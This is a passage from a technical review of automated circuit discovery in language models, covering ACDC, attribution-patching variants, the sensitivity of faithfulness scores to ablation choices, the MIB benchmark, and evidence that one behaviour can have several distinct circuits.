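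The output is still a useful place to start. Chris Mathwin and four colleagues ran ACDC on prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small completes with "he". In the resulting graph, the node with the most incoming connections was the layer 7 MLP block at the word "is". Conmy and colleagues doubt that simpler tools would have revealed this. Mathwin's team then examined attention patterns and ran path-patching experiments to check that information about the name traveled through "is".

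### Faster methods

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced all those runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each number inside the model changes. The attribution score of an edge from a sender to a receiver is

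(sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · (gradient of the metric at the receiver's input).

If a sender's output is a single number, 2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, the change is −3.0. With a gradient of 0.4, the score is −3.0 × 0.4 = −1.2, which predicts that patching the edge would lower the logit difference by 1.2. One run on each prompt gives the outputs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so the circuit can include a head that works against the right answer.

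The estimate would be exact if the metric changed at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one, but it often does not. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall. The researchers caution that circuits found by people are an imperfect benchmark and suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining edges.

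EAP fails where the metric is flat, because the gradients it relies on are zero there. In the OR gate above, both heads output 1, and slightly reducing either output leaves the result at 1. EAP therefore discards both edges, while ACDC would have kept one. For a similar reason, EAP cannot use the KL divergence. The full model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero at that point.

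Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by taking gradients at several points instead of one. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), mixes the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in changing proportions:

blend k = corrupted + (k/m) · (clean − corrupted), for k = 1, 2, …, m.

The method runs the model on each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the same difference in outputs as before. The researchers used five blends (m = 5), which were 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.

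Suppose the two heads in the OR gate output 0 on the corrupted prompt and their outputs rise in proportion to the blend. At 20% and 40% the gate has not yet reached 1, and the gradient for each head is 1. At the other three points it is 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so each edge gets a score of (0 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.4. EAP-IG would then keep both edges, even though patching either one alone has no effect. It describes the gate better here because it approximates single-edge patching badly. In a deep model the heads' outputs may not rise so evenly, so EAP-IG is not guaranteed to keep both edges.

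Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six behaviours in GPT-2 small. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by corrupting everything outside it. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every behaviour. One of the widest gaps was on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are"), where EAP's circuits failed entirely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP, unlike the other methods, had not given a high score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching passed 0.8.

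Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the parts that produced it, under rules meant to ensure that no credit is lost or invented. RelP achieves this by treating some quantities as constants, fixed at their clean values:

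- the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each reading;
- the weights with which a head attends to each position;
- the part of an MLP's activation function that determines how much of its input gets through.

With these held fixed, most of the model behaves as if it were linear. For MLP blocks, RelP can approximate real patching much better than ordinary attribution patching does. In GPT-2 Large, on IOI prompts, its correlation with real patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching, and it required about the same amount of computation.

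The gains for attention outputs were smaller, perhaps partly because the method holds attention weights constant. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where the name mover heads attend. Holding the weights constant leaves out any effect a head has by changing them.

Faster circuit discovery produces larger circuits. Khadka compared the smallest circuits that ACDC and EAP-IG found in GPT-2 small with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, measured on a similar scale based on KL divergence. EAP-IG needs only a few runs to compute its scores.

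| Behaviour | Edges, ACDC | Runs of the model, ACDC | Edges, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 |
| Docstring prompts | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 |

For the first two behaviours, the method that uses less compute does almost as well. For IOI, it needs nearly five times as many edges, all of which someone would have to interpret. ACDC can also fail. On "The capital of France is", none of the thresholds Khadka tried produced a circuit with faithfulness above 0.72.

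The approximations also disagree with each other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models released since 2024. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. When circuits were built from each method's top 10% of components on each prompt, the two methods shared only 23% of the components that either chose for a task. Both methods estimate the effect of patching, so at least one of them must often be far from the true effect.

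Researchers have many other options, including Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) offer thirteen discovery algorithms in one library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. Eleven of them require a corrupted counterpart for every prompt. Seth and colleagues think researchers keep returning to the same few tasks mainly because these prompt pairs take work to construct.

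Most of these methods differ in how they decide which edges matter, but their results have the same form. *S^3martCirc* (2026) observes that even methods that learn what to keep mostly model which components matter, not how they contribute. A line of output might read "head 8.6 → query of head 9.9, score −0.8". In Wang and colleagues' account, this edge carries information that a name mover uses to avoid one of the two names, but no one could infer that from the score.

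### When a circuit would explain a behaviour

For some purposes the list is enough. Seth and colleagues' library uses circuits to decide which parts of a model to prune, for example, and this does not require knowing what the parts compute. To explain the behaviour, a discovered circuit would have to meet five conditions:

1. It reproduces the behaviour fully.
2. It is the mechanism the model uses when nothing is ablated.
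3. The examples it was found on share that mechanism.
4. Each part has a function that someone can state.
5. People can follow how the functions combine to produce the behaviour.

The search tests only whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and this test is incomplete. ACDC checks the average divergence over a set of prompts, which can be low even when the circuit fails on some of them. Full reproduction would also include the model's low-confidence answers and errors, which depend partly on components like the negative name mover heads.

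A circuit could pass that test without being the mechanism the model normally uses. During the test, the rest of the model receives corrupted activations, which doesn't happen when it runs normally. In the example of the redundant edges, a circuit with only A's edge or only B's edge reproduces the output almost perfectly, but the intact model uses both. One way to detect this is to remove the discovered circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour disappears, which it would not in this example.

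Researchers usually combine results over many prompts, so the prompts need to share a mechanism. If half the prompts relied on one set of heads and half on another, the combined circuit would include both sets and describe a procedure that the model does not carry out on any prompt. Li and Subramani argue for checking that the same parts recur across examples, since otherwise the combined circuit is too noisy to describe the task.

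To work out what each part of a circuit does, Wang and colleagues used a copy score, altered sentences and repeated random tokens. *S^3martCirc* calls this step subjective and hard to scale, and researchers have begun trying to use AI systems for it. The choice of graph can make this step harder. In the Docstring model, head 1.4 does different jobs at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues used one node for the whole head to save computing time, and they note that nobody could have separated the two jobs from ACDC's output alone.

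Even a correctly labelled list of parts might be too long to follow. Wang and colleagues could describe 26 heads in a few steps because the heads fell into seven classes, but 1,000 labelled edges may well not group so neatly. Keeping the description short also conflicts with the first requirement. Lowering ACDC's threshold far enough to include the negative name movers produced a circuit of 443 edges, which was more complete than the nine-head version but much harder to understand.

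## What a high faithfulness score shows

The usual evidence for a discovered circuit is its faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else. A high score does not prove that the model does the task the way the circuit does, because a circuit can score well with half of the mechanism missing, and its score can change a great deal depending on how researchers ablate the rest.

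### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the IOI circuit. They use F for the average logit difference, so F(M) is its value for the full model M, and F(C) is its value for a circuit C when every node outside C is ablated. C ∖ K is the circuit with a set of nodes K also ablated, and M ∖ K is the model with only K ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
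- Completeness: |F(M ∖ K) − F(C ∖ K)| should be small for every set K of nodes in C.
- Minimality: for every node v in C, there should be some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C ∖ K) − F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Completeness requires that removing the same components from the circuit and the model leave the two with similar performance. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model containing two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, that feed into an OR gate. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them is intact and 0 otherwise. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful, because it has the same logit difference as the full model. But if all of C₁ is removed from both, the circuit's logit difference falls to 0, while the model's stays at 3 because it still has C₂. This gap of 3 shows that C₁ is incomplete.

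The minimality test allows for a set K because of the same redundancy. When C₁ and C₂ are both intact, every node looks dispensable, because the other circuit can still perform the task after any one node is deleted. Deleting a node of C₁ lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0 only if C₂ is already ablated.

Most current work reports faithfulness as a normalised score. Mueller and colleagues use

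f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the metric, usually the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the same formula and point out that it has no fixed limits. It exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, and it falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

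A faithfulness score depends on the baseline. In the invented patching example from the first section, the logit difference was 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.6 on the corrupted one. If a circuit's logit difference is 2.0, its normalised score, which uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline, is (2.0 + 2.6) / (3.0 + 2.6) = 0.82. With a baseline of zero, the score is 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67. A circuit with no preference between the two names would still have a normalised score of 0.46.

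### The IOI circuit's own scores

The 26-head circuit has an average logit difference of 3.10, compared with the model's 3.56. It therefore retains 87% of the model's logit difference, with a faithfulness gap of 0.46.

Completeness is harder to check, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues first removed random sets of heads and then whole classes, and the circuit and the model responded similarly. They then ran a greedy search, adding one head at a time, to look for the set whose removal would open the largest gap between their logit differences. For the worst set it found, the gap was 3.09. That is 87% of the full model's 3.56, the same percentage as the faithfulness score, but this gap should be close to zero.

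One set from the search consisted of two name movers, two induction heads (one of them "fuzzy") and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed heads from different classes, the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

The researchers also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it would be the better circuit, despite having half as many heads. It did much worse on completeness. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the circuit, the model kept far more of its logit difference. The greedy search found similarly large completeness gaps for both circuits.

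All 26 heads passed the minimality test, meaning that each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56 for some choice of K. This threshold is low, and because the score is an absolute value, a head can also pass by lowering the logit difference. Removing the third name mover, 9.6, when 9.9 and 10.0 were already ablated raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Heads that take over

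Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. The model's logit difference fell by only 5%, even though the ablated heads write the answer. Heads that had contributed little became the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the right answer less, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it.

The researchers added the eight strongest of the newly important heads to the circuit. Four of them resemble ordinary name movers even in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and one attends mostly to the first "John". The researchers suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so makes backups useful.

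In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it factual prompts and measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the most likely next token. Then they ablated one attention layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured again. In their examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution, while late MLP blocks that had been lowering the same logit now lowered it less. The compensation was only partial. Still, for most layers, ablation gave a smaller estimate of importance than the direct contribution did, although the researchers had expected it to be at least as large.

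Any method that measures a component's importance by removing it, including activation patching, ACDC and the approximations to them, can underestimate that importance when later components compensate for the removal. Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If the later head adds 1.0 once the name mover is gone, the total falls only to 1.0. The name mover would get a score of 0.5 for a contribution of 2.0.

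In GPT-2 small, the error is large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored groups of IOI heads by removing them, and the backup name movers scored 0.74 against 0.14 for the name movers. They compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the removal test her throw made no difference. It does make a difference if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits. When the researchers likewise held sampled sets of later heads at their normal values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

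This remedy does not always improve circuit discovery. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held all the eligible later heads fixed during their search, the circuits they found for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B scored worse on all of the three measures they used. On Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits became more specific to the task but less faithful.

Researchers also disagree about whether the later parts react to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts were already opposing the ablated part, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values, described by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value,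 at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

If a later unit switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, they found roughly straight lines,

contribution = own + γλ,

where *own* and γ are constants for that unit. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). For 68 of the 81 units the slope γ was reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. Of the ten IOI heads they could test in GPT-2 small, seven followed such a line, all with a negative slope. The account fits McDougall and colleagues' explanation of head 10.7, which would have less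 to suppress once the name movers are gone.

Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in the larger models, and they chose units whose output vocabulary related to truth or falsity, so the share of compensating units may differ elsewhere. If their account is right, these opposing units belong in any full description of the mechanism, because they are at work before any ablation. The apparent amount of compensation would then also depend on the type of ablation, because zero, mean and resample ablation each perturb the model by a different amount, which also varies from prompt to prompt.

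### Same circuit, different score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much the faithfulness score itself depends on such choices. They list six things a researcher has to decide:

1. how finely to divide the model;
2. whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output;
3. what to put in place of the removed activations;
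4. whether to ablate at every token position or to spare the positions named in the circuit;
5. whether to remove clean information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
6. whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices in measuring faithfulness. The researchers then rescored the IOI circuit under different settings, starting with the original one, which had given a score of 87%. They also varied the prompts and the averaging method.

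| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from a three-name sentence instead of a mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
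| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing one average by the other | Substantially higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues were most concerned about the setting that ablates edges and respects token positions, because it comes closest to the hypothesis Wang and colleagues had proposed. In that setting, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

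Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. The docstring circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation when the researchers ablated edges. A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, got 0% of answers right with resample ablation, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three sports. The replacement activations, taken from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, pushed the model towards that sport. The people who found this circuit were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result does not refute their findings.

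### Averages that hide errors

Even with all of these choices fixed, a good average can conceal large errors on individual prompts. Suppose a circuit gives these logit differences on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 175% |
| Prompt 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −50% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 62.5% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit's logit difference is 3.0 away from the model's on both prompts and the circuit picks the wrong name on the second. Averaging the two percentages lowers the score to 62.5%, although for the real IOI circuit it raised the score. Percentages for single prompts are also unstable. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2.0, the circuit scores 20,000% on that prompt.

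In the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found outliers among the faithfulness scores for individual prompts that reached tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50 percentage points. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, because when scores vary this much, a good average may be partly due to errors that cancel out.

### What counts as the task

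Miller and colleagues respond by treating the ablation method as part of any claim about a circuit. Their example is a transformer compiled from a known program, so the right circuit should not be in doubt. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the tokens' positions. These are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit does not need the edge. But setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so under zero ablation the circuit has to include the edge.

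This explains the result in the previous section, where ACDC recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly with zero ablation but not with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct edges as those needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation both to define the correct edges and to search for them, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

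For IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name next. Mean ablation over three-name sentences suits one who takes that prediction as given and wants to study only how the model picks the right name. A score therefore has a definite meaning when it is reported with its prompts, metric and ablation, and two different scores for the same circuit may both be correct because they measure different things. This is a good argument against calling the scores arbitrary, but it does not address the variation between prompts, which remains after all the choices have been made, or heads that take over from one another.

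### Comparison with random circuits

Another way to give a score meaning is to compare it with what chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built statistical tests for this purpose and applied them to six known circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
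- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three.

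A circuit that is always slightly weaker than the model would fail the equivalence test, because the test counts how often one outperforms the other and ignores by how much. The minimality result is more informative. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that every IOI head matters, because they used Conmy and colleagues' edge list. Some of the surplus edges may come from the way that list joined whole classes of heads.

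The more lenient tests show that the circuits contain something specific to their tasks. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more harm than removing random edges from outside it.

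The removal results need some caution, however. Replacing activations with corrupted ones throughout the model changed its output on IOI and Greater-Than less than replacing them only in the circuit. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

### The MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark fixes the method because scores are sensitive to it. Mueller and colleagues pair each prompt with a set counterfactual and withhold a private test set whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and science questions from ARC, a school-level test. The models are GPT-2 small and three from 2024, the largest being Llama-3.1 8B.

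Mueller and colleagues also separate two aims that earlier papers had mixed up. For each method, they plot normalised faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The area under this curve, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), rewards finding parts that help the model give the right answer. The area between the curve and 1, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is 0 at best and rewards matching the model, including the parts that work against the right answer.

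In a public competition run on MIB in 2025, three teams entered eight circuit discovery methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results. One team had noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, and its method discards such edges. The table compares its CMD with those of ordinary EAP-IG and of random circuits:

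| Task and model | Random circuits | EAP-IG | EAP-IG without unstable edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ARC (harder questions), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 | not tested |

On IOI and arithmetic, automated methods now find circuits that match the model's average behaviour almost perfectly across sizes. They do less well on the harder question-answering tasks, but they have continued to improve. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP beat the original MIB baselines on three of the five Llama tasks and came second on the other two.

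A high CPR is harder to interpret. A value of 1 would mean that the circuits match the model on average. The best entry on IOI in GPT-2 small, which averaged the scores of four methods, reached 2.43, so its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. These circuits may be useful for finding the parts of the model that help with the task, but they describe the model poorly.

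To check which edges each method recovers, MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, EAP-IG scored 0.71. Patching each edge individually scored 0.28, worse than random scores, although it had a near-perfect CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing edges one at a time misses how they act together. Its two results come from different models, but they suggest that a method can do well on faithfulness without finding the right edges.

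How a curve is summarised can also determine which method scores best. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of two curves for the same task. One recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while the other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rank the second curve higher, because they give sizes between 1% and 2% no more weight than sizes between 50% and 51%. A summary that gives small circuits more weight ranks the first curve higher. On twelve MIB combinations of task and model, their method did far better on CMD than a rival, Matryoshka Attribution, which had the higher CPR mostly because its circuits overshot.

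They also propose two measures of what faithfulness leaves out. "Kill" is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. "Net" is kill minus the average damage that the removal does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative for three of them. The heads it ranked highest tended to be the same from task to task, so removing them damaged the other tasks more than the intended one.

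### The claim a good score supports

For the IOI circuit, the 87% means roughly that its 26 attention heads and the MLP blocks are enough to produce most of the model's average preference for the right name when the other heads are fixed at their average outputs on three-name sentences. Shi and colleagues' comparison with random circuits shows that this localisation is not due to luck. Researchers can use the result to decide which heads to study first.

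Even when a circuit has a high faithfulness score, the heads outside it may not be idle. They may supply something that is the same on every prompt, which mean ablation preserves, or they may be able to take over if the circuit is removed. Showing that the model depends on the circuit requires removing it and checking what else stops working. The circuit's score on a particular prompt is needed to show that it accounts for the answer there. Even a circuit that passed both checks might be one of several that do equally well, and Rai and colleagues found that a faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts.

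## Whether there is a single circuit to find

Researchers write about "the IOI circuit" as though GPT-2 small had only one. Benchmarks score search methods on how well they recover a known circuit, or on how small a circuit they find. Both practices assume that a behaviour has one mechanism, or nearly one, which a good enough search will find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and argues that it is false.

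When two searches return different circuits, the cause could be noise, in which case more prompts would bring the results together. The criteria could also be too loose, so that many circuits would pass even with unlimited data. Or the model may compute the answer by several routes at once, with each circuit capturing only some of them. Each explanation has a different remedy (more data, stricter tests, or a larger circuit that includes every route), and a low overlap between two circuits doesn't show which explanation applies.

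### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample that should come with a margin of error. They first measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small by patching each edge on each prompt, without approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

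Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, but the search must then either include or exclude each edge. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cut-off falls between them. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, which is more than twice the gap. A new sample of prompts could easily swap which of the two edges is included.

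To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers ran EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts 100 times, drawing at random from the original dataset with repeats allowed. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

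| What changed | Average overlap | Outputs that differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72. Resampling is a demanding test because each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average. The last row cannot be compared directly with the others because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Circuits from the Llama models varied more than those from GPT-2 small.

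Changing the search settings could affect the circuit even more than changing the prompts. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one variant of EAP-IG returned 10 edges and another returned 28, with only three in common. But on IOI, the same comparison produced poor circuits, with 3 to 12 edges and outputs that differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement among poor circuits is weak evidence that several good ones exist.

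Méloux and colleagues found the variation one would expect if no unique circuit existed, but they caution that part of it may come from small samples or crude approximations, which better methods could reduce. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a network small enough to search exhaustively, it is easier to tell whether the criteria themselves allow more than one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It then tested every subnetwork on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

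The perfect circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. Each interpretation treats a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in a way that is consistent with their activations. XOR itself can be described in several ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

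The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that held the intermediate results. They tested each match by swapping the neurons' values between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they could be matched to the neurons in 159 different ways. So this stricter causal test did not single out one explanation either.

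As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Some of this multiplicity is less troubling than it looks, because the count includes circuits that differ only by a superfluous connection. Even so, preferring simpler explanations did not leave just one. XOR also constrains an explanation very little, since it has only four combinations of inputs (to which the researchers added a little noise). When they trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model uses the same components for a vast number of tasks, which might narrow the possibilities, but it also has far more components to combine. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, and say that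 anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

### Looking for a second IOI circuit

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. Each edge has an adjustable number *l*, which a sigmoid function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping the edge. The method adjusts these numbers to minimise

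loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap,

where the λs are weights. The fidelity term is high when the circuit gets the task wrong, the sparsity term when it has many edges, and the completeness term when the rest of the model can still do the task. The overlap term is the researchers' addition. Once they have a circuit R, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

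overlap = (1 / number of edges in the model) × the sum of σ(*l*) over the edges in R.

On IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the circuits are nearly as unrelated as random sets.

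Restarting the search from different random values, with no overlap penalty, gave a pair of circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. A researcher who ran the method twice might take that as partial agreement and never learn that pairs with much less overlap existed. The same procedure found pairs of circuits for eight other tasks, including several tests of grammar. All the circuits were at least 91% accurate, and the overlaps ranged from 5% to 11%.

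The two IOI circuits differ mainly in the connections between their nodes. They share 64% of the nodes that appear in either circuit, but each circuit includes about 70% of all nodes, so choosing nodes at random would produce an overlap of about 54%.

Over 20 runs with the penalty, the IOI circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 distinct edges, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. However, appearing in all 20 is a strict test, because an edge with an 85% chance of selection in each run would have only a 4% chance of passing it.

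Other methods also returned different circuits after changes that should not matter. ACDC's results can depend on the order in which it visits redundant edges, and the heads within a layer have no natural order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads and kept the threshold fixed, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they averaged 2,195 edges, of which 302 appeared in every run. EAP returned different edges when only the names in the prompts changed.

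### Why different edges can add up to the same answer

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rival circuits should be common. It treats a circuit's effect as a sum of contributions and shows that different sets of edges can have almost the same sum:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores on each prompt. The effect of a circuit is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
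2. Divide the range of possible sums into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, and their scores differ by at most δ.
3. If a cell contains more circuits than could overlap heavily with any one of them, it must contain two circuits with little in common.
4. If the full model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, a circuit whose scores are close to the model's will give the same answer.

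Suppose there are ten edges, and each contributes a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 252 ways to choose a circuit of five edges, but only 51 possible totals (0 to 50), so on average about five circuits share each total.

The argument has a gap between the second step and the fourth. Counting shows that two circuits match each other, but they must also match the full model. In the example, two circuits might both total 17 when the whole set of edges totals 60. The proof assumes, rather than derives, that the circuits' scores are close to the model's. It is also a strong assumption that contributions are fixed in IOI, where what a name mover writes depends on the output of the S-inhibition heads.

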